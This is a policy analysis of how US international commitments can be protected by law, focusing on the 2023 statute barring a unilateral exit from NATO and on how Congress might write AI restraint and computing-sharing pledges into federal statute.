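Since the late 1930s, well over 90% of US international agreements have been executive agreements. Many of these are congressional-executive agreements, which Congress approves by ordinary legislation. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was one, and in 2018 the White House asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether Trump could leave it without returning to Congress.

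The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the president could withdraw from NAFTA, a congressional-executive agreement, without Congress. It reasoned that such an agreement consists of an international agreement and a US statute. The president can end the international agreement by following its exit procedure, which for NAFTA meant giving six months' notice. The statute may stay in force, depending on how Congress worded it. As a precedent, OLC cited President Ford's 1975 notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization, which it had joined with congressional approval. Several members of Congress opposed the decision, but apparently none argued that Ford needed their consent. *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Bradley 2018) argues that if presidents can withdraw from treaties on their own, there is no persuasive reason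 to treat these agreements differently.

Opponents argue that Congress should have a say in ending a trade agreement because the Constitution gives it, not the president, the power to regulate foreign commerce. OLC answered that presidents had ended many commercial treaties alone. Its NAFTA opinion covered only agreements that Congress had approved without limiting the president's right to leave. A benefit-sharing agreement could include such a limit, but OLC's position on Open Skies suggests that the executive branch would now call it unconstitutional. Putting the benefits in a separate law may be more useful. If Congress passed a law providing computing power to partner countries, ending the agreement would not repeal it.

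A later president can end a sole executive agreement without Congress, but some agreements survive a change of administration. On 19 January 1981, his last full day in office, Jimmy Carter concluded an agreement with Iran that freed American hostages and sent American legal claims against Iran to a tribunal. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against Carter, carried it out. Although the hostages were already home, Iranian money set aside for American claimants gave the new administration a reason to continue.

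A president can leave a non-binding arrangement without following a legal exit procedure because the arrangement creates no legal obligation. The Obama administration described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments. Trump ended American participation in May 2018 with a speech and a memorandum to his officials.

### Whether treaties last longer

Treaties have tended to outlast executive agreements, even if presidents can leave both with similar ease. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) used survival analysis to compare agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, counting an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. In any given year, treaties were significantly less likely to end than executive agreements, even after controlling for the president, the subject, the partner country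 and the degree of divided government.

Two replies question whether Nyarko's method measures reliability. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) objects that governments design many agreements to expire. For example, the United States made four successive food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry in a series like that as a death, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world included 76 that involved the United States. Of those, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have a planned end date.

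Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, pointed out that the State Department's list does not show why an agreement ended. The other party may have left, or both may have agreed on a replacement. A treaty that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades. Swaine also disputed the idea that foreign governments insist on treaties as proof that the US is serious. In two standard examples, the 1979 and 2002 nuclear arms agreements with Moscow, it was US senators who demanded the treaty form.

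The broad support an agreement needs to win 67 Senate votes may also be what makes it last, rather than its treaty form. Nyarko's data end before the withdrawals of the Trump years and include many routine agreements, on subjects such as taxation and postal services, that presidential candidates have little reason to attack. The data are therefore weak evidence that treaty form would stop a determined administration from withdrawing.

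### Rejoining after an exit

A later president may be able to rejoin a treaty without another 67 Senate votes. The law professor Jean Galbraith argued in 2020 that the Senate's original consent normally remains valid after a withdrawal. Nobody has tested this in court. Some participants in the Brookings meeting doubted Galbraith's argument, noting that the usual examples of rejoining involve organisations that Congress had separately authorised the president to join.

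If the exit was unlawful, a new president could instead declare that the United States had never left. The participants preferred this wording because talk of "rejoining" might concede that the withdrawal was valid. Indonesia's return to the United Nations is a rough precedent. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving, and when it returned the following year, the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation and did not require a new application.

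Legal authority to rejoin an agreement is of little use if the other parties are no longer committed to it. Biden had criticised the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin, citing Russian violations, and Russia left that December. A lapse would be worse for an AI restraint pledge, because a rival could not be sure what the United States had built in the meantime.

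Rejoining also does not make it harder to leave again. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, at the end of 1984, announced its return in 2002, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration gave notice that the country would leave a third time, at the end of 2026.

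## The 2023 law against leaving NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries whose 1949 founding treaty commits each member to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Trump reportedly considered leaving NATO seriously during his first term, and in December 2023 Congress passed a law to stop any president from doing so alone. The law is a statutory bar, which forbids the president to take a named step without approval from Congress or the Senate. It appears to be the first such bar on leaving a Senate-approved treaty.

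Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who is now secretary of state, sponsored the measure. It became Section 1250A of the annual defence act and is in the U.S. Code as *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (2023). No president has yet tried to leave NATO despite the law, so lawyers can only argue about how the courts would rule.

### What the law forbids

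Under Section 1250A, a president needs approval to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the treaty. Suspending a treaty temporarily pauses a country's obligations, while the other three verbs all mean leaving permanently. Scott Anderson, the lawyer who first outlined the proposal, explains that the law takes its definitions from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work (Anderson (2024), *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO*). A president therefore gains little by calling a withdrawal something else.

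Either two-thirds of the senators present or an ordinary act of Congress can approve withdrawal. The act is the easier route because it needs only a majority in each house, and a president who wanted to leave would sign it. But most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.

The law also bars officials from using any federal money to support a decision to leave, "directly or indirectly". Sending a diplomatic note costs almost nothing, so this ban would not stop an exit by itself, but it could help Congress get a court to hear its case. The U.S. Code requires the president to consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and then notify them in writing at least 180 days before acting. Another clause prevents the law from being read as permission for a president to leave other treaties without Congress. Without that clause, a president could have argued that by protecting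 NATO, Congress had given up its claim over the others.

The version that first passed the Senate also let either chamber, by resolution, authorise its own lawyers to oppose an unlawful exit in court. House negotiators had that clause removed. Participants in the July 2026 Brookings session recalled unease about committing Congress to lawsuits decades in the future, and said the sponsors eventually had to choose between dropping the clause and losing the whole provision.

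Anderson regards the omission as the law's main defect. The threat of a lawsuit is more believable if Congress commits to suing before any exit. Once the president has acted, a chamber run by the president's own party may refuse to sue. The Senate's clause would have solved only part of this problem, because a chamber would still have had to pass a resolution. The U.S. House of Representatives' *NATO Edge Act* (2025), a bill to restore the clause, has the same limitation and would expire in 2033. Congress has not enacted it.

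### How an exit would unfold

Article 13 of the treaty allows a member to leave one year after notifying the US government, which keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law* (Doliński, 2026) points out the paradox that an American president would therefore have to notify their own government.

A president who obeyed the notice rules would need about 18 months to leave: 180 days after telling Congress, plus the one year the treaty requires. A president who thought the law unconstitutional would probably skip the 180 days, as Trump skipped the notice period for the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. To complete an exit before his term ends on 20 January 2029, Trump would have to give notice under Article 13 by 20 January 2028, and tell Congress by late July 2027 if he also observed the 180 days. If he gave notice later, the year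 would end under a successor, who could cancel the notice.

If opponents sued before the president gave notice, a judge might call the case premature, and if they waited until a year after notice, a judge might say it was too late to help. Several participants in the Brookings session therefore thought the year between was probably the only workable time to sue. Others replied that an unlawful notice does not start the one-year period, which would leave opponents more time.

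Doliński would have Congress go to court earlier. In his view, an order blocking the exit would work only if a judge issued it before the president gave notice of withdrawal, because after that the treaty's one-year period would run regardless of any American court ruling. Congress could sue during the 180-day warning period. But a president prepared to defy the ban on leaving has no obvious reason to give the warning, so opponents could not count on having those 180 days.

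### Who could sue

Standing to sue may be a bigger obstacle than the constitutional question. A citizen's general interest in lawful government does not count as the concrete injury a plaintiff must show. Most American dealings with NATO go through the executive branch, so many of the people with the closest ties to the alliance work for the president.

| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | What helps or hinders the claim |
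|---|---|---|
| Americans employed by NATO | They could lose jobs reserved for citizens of member states | Probably fewer than 100 people; NATO could change its staff rules and keep them |
| Virginia, through Old Dominion University or the City of Norfolk | Both appear to have contracts with a NATO command based in Norfolk | A state is harder to intimidate than a company, but the contracts would have to be at risk |
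| Large defence contractors | They could lose contracts signed directly with NATO bodies | Clear financial harm, but little appetite for suing the administration |
| Small firms funded by NATO's DIANA innovation programme | They could lose awards that make up much of their revenue | More to lose, and so more willing to sue |
| The House or the Senate | The president spent money that the chamber had refused | A majority of the chamber must want the lawsuit |
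| Congress as a whole | The president overrode its vote | Both chambers must agree; Congress has apparently never authorised such a suit |
| A group of 34 senators | The president took away their power to block an exit | Their argument conflicts with Section 1250A |

Private plaintiffs might also rely on other laws. The Congressional Research Service lists statutes that give NATO staff special visas, ease arms exports to members and simplify some defence purchases. These laws would stay in force after the US left NATO, but a business or a family could argue that leaving had put its rights under them in doubt.

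Individual members of Congress have little chance of establishing standing to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that legislators generally cannot sue over an injury to the institution they belong to. The Court left open the possibility of suits by legislators whose decisive votes had been nullified, and it attached some weight to whether a chamber had authorised the suit.

The ban on spending may let a single chamber overcome this obstacle. In a 2020 case about Trump's border wall, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress cannot sue merely because a president has exceeded his authority under a statute, but that either chamber can sue if he spends money without its consent, since the Constitution gives each chamber the power to refuse. The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside for unrelated reasons, so it is no longer binding. Anderson still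 thinks it is a good guide to how the same court would treat a NATO case. The House could act quickly because its rules let a small leadership group authorise lawsuits.

The argument for the 34 senators is bolder and relies on the strict form of the mirror principle. Under that principle they could block an exit, so a president who withdrew anyway would have nullified their votes. But Section 1250A also permits exit by ordinary majorities in both houses, so the senators would have to argue that this part of the law is unconstitutional. That is awkward for anyone who wants a court to enforce the rest.

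Even a chamber with standing would face a mismatch, because it needs a constitutional injury to sue but its strongest argument is that the president broke a statute. To connect the two, one participant in the Brookings session proposed arguing that the statute changes the constitutional limits on the president's power and that the chamber is defending those limits.

Someone would probably have standing to sue. A small firm that lost a NATO award would have a financial loss of the kind courts routinely recognise. A suit by a chamber of Congress would carry more weight, but a chamber would sue only if its majority was willing to confront the president.

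### Whether judges would decide the case

The government would next ask the court to dismiss the case as a political question, as four justices would have done in *Goldwater v. Carter*. Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a judge mainly considers whether the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch and whether legal standards exist for resolving it.

Congress's position has improved since *Goldwater*. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport dispute, the Supreme Court held with only one dissent that judges could decide whether a foreign policy statute was constitutional. The Court described examining text, structure and history to reach that decision as normal work for judges. A suit under Section 1250A would raise the same type of question. *Goldwater* did not, because Congress had passed no law against ending the treaty.

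The executive branch could reply that the 2012 case concerned a passport entry, which is very different from a military alliance. The four justices in *Goldwater* stressed that the Taiwan treaty committed the United States to use force in defence of a foreign government, as the North Atlantic Treaty also does. They added that different treaties may call for different ways of ending them, so no single legal standard exists. But those four were not a majority, and the 2012 case is more recent and closer on the most important point, a president's refusal to follow a statute. If a court found that a plaintiff had standing, it would probably decide the merits.

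### The constitutional arguments

Section 1250A puts a unilateral exit from NATO in the *Youngstown* category where presidential power is weakest. To defend the exit, the president would have to prove that the power to leave treaties is exclusively presidential, as the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) claimed in 2020.

The government's lawyers would first argue that the Constitution's silence on leaving treaties does not help Congress. The Supreme Court has found exclusive presidential powers that the text does not mention, including the powers to recognize foreign governments and dismiss senior officials. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), a case about criminal immunity, it held that Congress cannot restrict a president's use of such powers. The lawyers would derive the power to leave treaties from the combination of clauses that give the president the executive power, command of the armed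 forces, and the authority to receive ambassadors and make treaties.

They would also argue that allies have to know where the United States stands, and that one president can tell them more clearly than 535 members of Congress. They would add that presidents have ended most treaties alone for the better part of a century. When the Supreme Court reviewed the history of recognition in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, it gave little weight to occasions when presidents had chosen to cooperate with Congress, and found it striking that Congress had never before contradicted a president by statute. By that standard, Congress has a thin record on treaty exits, since it passed its first outright ban only in 2023. Congress could still check the president by cutting budgets, rejecting nominees and passing its own laws on European defence.

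Congress's lawyers would answer that recognition is a poor comparison, because the Constitution gives the legislature no part in recognising governments but requires the Senate's consent to treaties. Leaving a treaty changes the country's obligations and domestic law as much as joining one does. Leaving an alliance also affects powers the Constitution gives Congress, such as declaring war, funding the armed forces and regulating foreign trade. The Court in *Kerry* declined to accept the executive branch's broader claim to exclusive control of diplomatic relations.

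Defenders of the law would say that before 2020 presidents had claimed only a power to leave treaties without Congress's help, not in defiance of a statute. Long practice also does not always decide such cases. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, although many statutes contained one. Congress could also argue from OLC's own reasoning that if a president leaves a treaty as part of a duty to execute the law, the president must execute Section 1250A too, because it is also a law.

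Two recent events also help Congress. When the provision became law, the Biden administration debated whether to question its constitutionality and chose to say nothing, which a court could treat as acceptance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the president over tariffs, so his lawyers can no longer assume the Court will defer to him in foreign affairs.

Congress has the better case, mainly because the president would need the power to withdraw from NATO to be exclusively his, and the Supreme Court has so far rarely found presidential powers in foreign affairs to be exclusive. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain because no court has ruled on a law of this kind. The Court's broad view of presidential power in the immunity case is also a good reason for caution.

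### A declaration instead of an order

Participants in the Brookings session favoured asking the court to declare that the notice was legally insufficient and that the United States was still a member. An injunction, which orders someone to act or not to act, would raise a separate dispute over whether judges may give orders to a president. The Supreme Court could decide that dispute first and never rule on the treaty question.

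The challengers could sue the State Department officials who receive and pass on notices as the treaty's depositary, since that task is clerical. Doliński expects the defendant to be the secretary of state, so Rubio could have to defend a breach of a law he sponsored. Neither side would dispute the basic facts, so a judge could rule without a long trial. But the administration now takes many of its defeats straight to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, so the challengers might get only one chance to present a full argument.

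A declaration from an American court would also give the other members grounds for treating the United States as still in the alliance. The Vienna Convention lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty if it gave that consent in manifest violation of a fundamental rule of its own law. The allies could apply the same idea to an exit. The standard is very high, but the court's judgment would make their argument about as strong as it could be. The World Health Organization similarly maintains that the United States has not validly left because an American law makes departure conditional on paying its dues.

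### The threats of 2026

The law came closest to being tested during the war with Iran in spring 2026, after European governments resisted Trump's calls to send ships to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 April he told Reuters that he was "absolutely" considering withdrawal (*Can Trump actually pull the U.S. out of NATO?*). CBS News reported that on the same day he told a British newspaper that American membership was "beyond reconsideration" and called the alliance a "paper tiger". Many people expected him to announce an exit in a televised address that night, but he did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

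The law came up in the debate immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Sponsored Law Now Blocking Trump From Exiting NATO* (2026) called it a major obstacle to leaving NATO. In an interview quoted by Good Morning America, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had said of leaving, "I don't think you can make that kind of a decision unilaterally."

In June Trump said that he could refuse to help NATO countries because they had not supported the operation in Iran (Oduah 2026, *Trump threatens to not help NATO countries if asked*). Days before NATO's July summit in Ankara, he called it "ridiculous" to continue such a "one sided" relationship (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. maintaining current support levels for NATO would be "ridiculous"*). After the summit, Doliński saw little short-term risk of withdrawal. By early December 2026, Trump had not given notice of withdrawal under Article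 13.

This is weak evidence that the law works. Trump also kept the US in NATO throughout his first term, before the law existed, and he may have made the 2026 threats mainly to extract concessions. The law probably made withdrawal harder, since it would have meant a fight with senators of his own party and a lawsuit he might lose. But the law did not stop him from making the threats, and such threats weaken an alliance even if nobody carries them out.

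On 24 September 2026 the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and the Republican Joe Wilson introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House to make leaving NATO harder. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, reports that it would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to submit a report on the legal basis, reasons and likely consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill also repeats the ban on spending and provides for fast votes and faster court review.

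Faster court review would be useful, because opponents may have only the year after the notice to win their case. But it would not settle who may sue, the weakness Anderson identified. The 30-day limit adds little, since existing law already forbids a president to leave without approval. The bill also presents withdrawal as a war powers question, an area where the Constitution gives Congress an explicit role. But Trump could veto the bill, and an administration that accepts OLC's opinion would regard it as no more binding than the 2023 law.

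### Staying in NATO without defending it

The North Atlantic Treaty requires very little of its members. Even after an armed attack, Article 5 obliges each only to take "such action as it deems necessary". A president could issue a statement of concern, deem it sufficient and claim to have complied. Experts quoted in the Daily Sabah in April said the president's lack of commitment mattered more than any law. On the day Trump threatened to leave, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declined to reaffirm that the United States would defend its allies.

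A participant in the Brookings session who had recently talked with Europeans reported that allied governments now worry less that the US will formally leave NATO than that it will stay and weaken the alliance. An administration could leave key posts empty, block exercises and decisions, or prevent Europeans from responding to a Russian attack. A plaintiff might argue that enough obstruction amounts to suspending the treaty, which Section 1250A forbids, but the law uses "suspend" in its technical sense, and judges would be reluctant to decide how much obstruction is enough. A court order to remain a member also could not make a president fight. Plaintiffs who sought an order to fight would have to prove standing again, and the government would argue that the order intruded on the president's command of the armed forces.

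Congress has tried to close this gap by limiting troop withdrawals from Europe. After the administration moved in October 2025 to cut American troops in Romania by nearly half, Congress set a minimum of 76,000 troops in Europe, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Congress wants to stop Trump troop withdrawal from Europe*. Trump signed the requirement into law that December, according to QOSHE's *Trump signs defense bill that forces boat strike video sharing* (2025). According to a Senate press release on Capitol Releases, the Pentagon may go below the minimum for more than 45 days only if the defence secretary and the American commander in Europe certify that the reduction is in the national interest and that they consulted NATO allies.

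The troop floor is harder to evade than a ban on exit because troop numbers are easy to check. Its weakness is that both officials who must certify a reduction answer to the president. The Cato Institute's *Congress Moves to Block Trump on European Defense Policy* (2025) presents Katherine Thompson's argument that such limits undermine presidential authority and civilian control of the military, and keep the United States paying for Europe's defence.

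In 2026 the administration ordered another 5,000 troops to withdraw, and a Senate committee drafted further limits. NOTUS reports that the committee's bill would require 120 days' notice before any troop reduction in a NATO country, forbid moving the army's equipment stores out of Europe and keep an American in the alliance's top military post. Each new limit addresses one specific way to weaken the alliance, which the administration has usually found before Congress acts.

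### How far the law would hold

Section 1250A makes it substantially harder for a president acting alone to leave NATO formally. The president would need at least a year, would probably face a lawsuit with a good chance of success, and would give the allies a legal argument for ignoring the withdrawal notice. These obstacles would probably deter an administration that merely disliked NATO, but a determined one might try anyway, relying on OLC's opinion and hoping that the case failed on standing. The law does almost nothing to stop such a president from hollowing out the US commitment to NATO, starting on the first day in office.

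If majorities in both chambers of Congress support the president in leaving NATO, the law's only remaining protection is the Senate's rules on ending debate. Supporters could approve an exit by ordinary legislation if they found 60 votes or changed those rules. The president might also leave without new legislation, breaking the law while both chambers declined to sue, so that only a few employees and contractors could bring a case. The law therefore depends heavily on whether both parties still have senators who care about the alliance. Two of the most prominent, the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and the Republican Thom Tillis, are retiring (Ahmadi (2026), in *The Senate’s NATO Backstop Is About to Lose Its Biggest Champions*).

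If a president also defied the courts, the law could not keep American forces committed to Europe. Congress could withhold money, block nominations or impeach the president, but these remedies need the same majorities that would have stopped the exit earlier. A court ruling against the withdrawal would still help a successor who wanted to declare that the United States had never left.

NATO is an unusually hard commitment to protect by statute, because its value depends on what a president will do in a crisis. An AI restraint pledge is easier to protect in one respect: the government usually has to do something to break it, such as fund a forbidden system or order its use, and Congress can prohibit that act as well as withdrawal from the pledge. A benefit-sharing pledge is more like NATO, since an administration can defeat it by doing nothing.

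## Writing AI limits and benefit-sharing into federal statute

Congress restricted the president's ability to give notice of withdrawal from NATO, but most American AI pledges have no such notice to restrict, so a statute protecting one has to govern the promised conduct itself. Congress can forbid officials to build or use a certain system, refuse to fund it, or order an agency to deliver a set amount of computing power every year. Such a law stays in force even if a president renounces the pledge that led to it.

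### Human control of nuclear weapons

Congress has already legislated on the subject of one AI pledge. In December 2024, about five weeks after the Lima understanding, the annual defence act made human control of nuclear weapons decisions American policy. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision, Section 1638, to the position Biden shared with China. Under the provision, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the need for positive human action when a president decides to use nuclear weapons, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. The advocacy group Encode, which helped draft the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.

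The text is weaker than that. It is headed "Sense of Congress", and its main sentence is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do. Courts generally treat such statements as opinions that create no enforceable duty, and the section has no penalty, spending ban or reporting requirement. It probably would not reduce a president's power to its "lowest ebb" either. The Congressional Research Service reads Supreme Court precedent as suggesting that Congress must restrict an action quite specifically before judges apply that standard.

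Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced in June 2026, would replace the policy with a ban. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from using AI to remove a human from the chain of decisions that informs and carries out a president's orders, including orders to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The ban would also cover other agencies that receive the Pentagon's AI systems. Twice a year, the defence secretary would have to tell Congress which deployed systems could not be certified as compliant.

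The bill's exceptions could undo much of this. The ban would not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that checks whether a launch order is genuine, or warns a president of incoming missiles, is arguably not a weapon system. Yet AI is more likely to be introduced into nuclear command through such software than through the missiles themselves. This looks like a drafting accident, and Congress could easily fix it. The bill also does not specify who could sue over a violation.

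Another clause would forbid the Pentagon to use AI in ways that violate an "international treaty or other legal obligation of the United States". If a president made a binding AI agreement, this clause would write the agreement's limits on military use into domestic law while the agreement lasted. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings would not qualify because they are non-binding. Like every other pending bill, the HALO Act lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Schiff would then have to reintroduce it.

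### Reviewing chip exports

Congress has also considered reviewing exports of advanced AI chips. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review licences for sales to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress has been able to block an arms sale only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. It has never stopped one this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them all.

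A review of this kind gives some protection to a promise to keep chips from a country, but none to a promise to supply them, because a president can cut off a partner if the government stops issuing licences.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Some restraint pledges would limit what American companies build, and a government can keep those pledges only if it has power over the companies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for advanced models, although the administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Because this system rests on executive action, a later administration could end it without Congress.

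*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals to put federal AI oversight into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so a hostile administration would control each scheme.

| Proposal | Main requirement | How an administration could weaken it without Congress |
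|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations check developers' safety measures | License lenient checkers or leave the rules unwritten |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approve every model |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards, and government evaluators work inside companies | Set weak standards or send too few evaluators |

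FRONTIER would be easy to undermine through delay and underfunding. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes the July 2026 version, which she has since revised. In that version, the commerce secretary appoints the official who writes the rules and licenses the checkers. That version gives the official 180 days to write the main rules, but agencies often miss such deadlines, and a lawsuit to enforce one can take years. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July version does little to establish the office that would carry out the law. An earlier draft, summarised in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, authorised $100 million a year for the regulator, but only for 2027 to 2029, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

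MONITOR is less vulnerable to neglect. If companies cannot release a model without approval, an understaffed regulator delays their products, which gives them a strong reason to demand that the government staff it. But they would also be happy with a regulator that approved everything.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that deals with the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A later administration could decline to use this power, and courts presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, its main duties would begin in September 2028, four months before the next inauguration. Its most durable part may be the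 rule making developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. If the final text lets injured people sue, they could enforce that rule without the Commerce Department.

### War powers and secret weapons programmes

Rules for companies would not be enough to reassure a rival worried about a surprise attack. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger part in any decision to launch a first strike, which they define as a pre-emptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Government lawyers have found ways around the resolution, arguing that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not involve "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

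Patell and Guest propose that Congress require consultation before any use of force against a foreign state. They warn that definitions written for older wars could miss an attack by AI. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A strike by autonomous systems that ended within an afternoon might meet neither condition. Congress did not pass that bill or two broader ones from 2021 and 2023.

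A president could also attack covertly. The law normally requires the president to notify the intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. The president may also tell nobody in advance and report later "in a timely fashion", which the White House and Congress have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest would set a fixed deadline and end the president's power to keep extending the secrecy after 180 days. If the action plausibly amounts to a use of force, they would also require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees.

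New weapons designed with AI would probably be developed in Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's most tightly guarded projects. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programs, so only the two senior members and two staff of each relevant committee learn the details. Patell and Guest propose that the Pentagon stop granting waivers for weapons derived from AI, or that Congress forbid waivers for some categories.

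These reforms would let more people object to an attack but would not prohibit one. Foreign governments could not attend the classified briefings, so they would have to trust that members of Congress would object in time and that the president would care. Patell and Guest also concede that new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were close, and so speed up the competition the rules were meant to calm.

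Congress would have a stronger constitutional basis for banning a weapon than for limiting a president's use of one in a crisis, since the Constitution gives it the power to raise and fund the armed forces. Precedent offers some support for limits on use too. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a ship on John Adams's orders, because Congress had authorised only a narrower kind of seizure. But the Congressional Research Service considers the division of power over the use of force unsettled. It also notes that the Supreme Court has treated Congress's failure to pass a proposed limit as a sign that Congress accepted the president's claim, so a failed restraint bill could strengthen the president's position.

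### A model clause

The two clauses below are an illustration, and nobody has introduced them in Congress. The restraint clause turns the Lima understanding into law:

> (1) No federal officer or employee may use an AI system to order or carry out the use of a nuclear weapon unless the President has ordered that use and a human has confirmed the order. (2) No agency may spend federal money to build, buy or operate a system designed to do what clause (1) forbids. (3) The Comptroller General shall report to Congress each year on compliance, including in secret programmes, and shall publish an unclassified summary. (4) Either house of Congress may sue to enforce this section. (5) This section expires after twelve years.

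The benefit-sharing clause supplies computing power to foreign universities:

> 1. The Secretary of Commerce shall give the universities on the attached list computing time equal to 2% of what federal agencies buy for civilian research that year, in equal shares.
> 2. The Secretary shall publish each month how much time every university received.
> 3. A listed university, or an American university working with it, may sue for time it did not receive.
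> 4. The President may suspend one university for 90 days after publishing evidence of misuse, and may extend the suspension only if Congress approves by law.
> 5. This section expires after eight years.

| Choice | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow prohibition or a measurable duty | Officials and judges can recognise a breach | Similar conduct, such as a non-nuclear AI attack, stays lawful |
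| A spending ban, in the restraint clause only | It applies before anyone uses the system, and helps a chamber show injury | Lawful warning systems may share parts with forbidden ones |
| Regular reports | Neglect becomes visible early | Secret details stay secret, and agencies may withhold records |
| A named plaintiff | Someone has permission to sue in advance | A chamber run by the president's party may decline |
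| No waiver for restraint, a short one for benefits | A president cannot suspend the whole pledge | The government has less room in an emergency |
| An expiry date | Later voters get a say | Opponents can wait for it |

The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, writes the restraint report because the president cannot dismiss that official. Naming a plaintiff does not by itself create standing, but a university that has lost computing time has the concrete injury that standing requires. The duty specifies an amount because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific, discrete action. A duty to "support AI development abroad" would therefore be almost impossible to enforce.

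Waiver provisions need the most careful drafting. In 1995 Congress ordered the State Department to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem by 1999, but let presidents delay the move for six months at a time on national security grounds. Presidents of both parties kept signing the waivers, and the embassy did not move until 2018.

### Fixed limits and changing technology

The usual objection to such limits is that AI changes faster than Congress can amend a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises FRONTIER for licensing outside experts "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls that bill "built to adapt" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

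Rules about testing are probably best left to regulators, because a law that defined dangerous models by today's measures would soon cover the wrong systems. But a hostile administration can change any decision that Congress leaves to a regulator. Congress can reduce this conflict by fixing the result in law and leaving the method open. For example, the nuclear clause does not depend on how an AI system works, and a share of federal computing keeps its value better than a fixed number of today's chips. Congress could also let regulators tighten a limit on their own but require a new law to loosen it.

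### How far a statute would hold

The restraint clause would be fairly strong against a president acting alone. Officers could refuse an order that broke it, and officials who knowingly spent money against the ban could face prosecution, though prosecutors have apparently never brought such a case. The administration's best response would be an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The office hosted Chinese officials anyway, and OLC concluded that Congress could not use its control of spending to restrict the president's diplomacy. The benefit clause would also hold reasonably well against such a president if the money were available, but the president could delay deliveries while the universities sued.

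A president with majorities in Congress would find the nuclear clause harder to undo than the computing clause. Repealing the nuclear clause would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, and senators would have to vote openly to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Congress could end the computing programme by not funding it in the next annual budget, and few American voters would notice.

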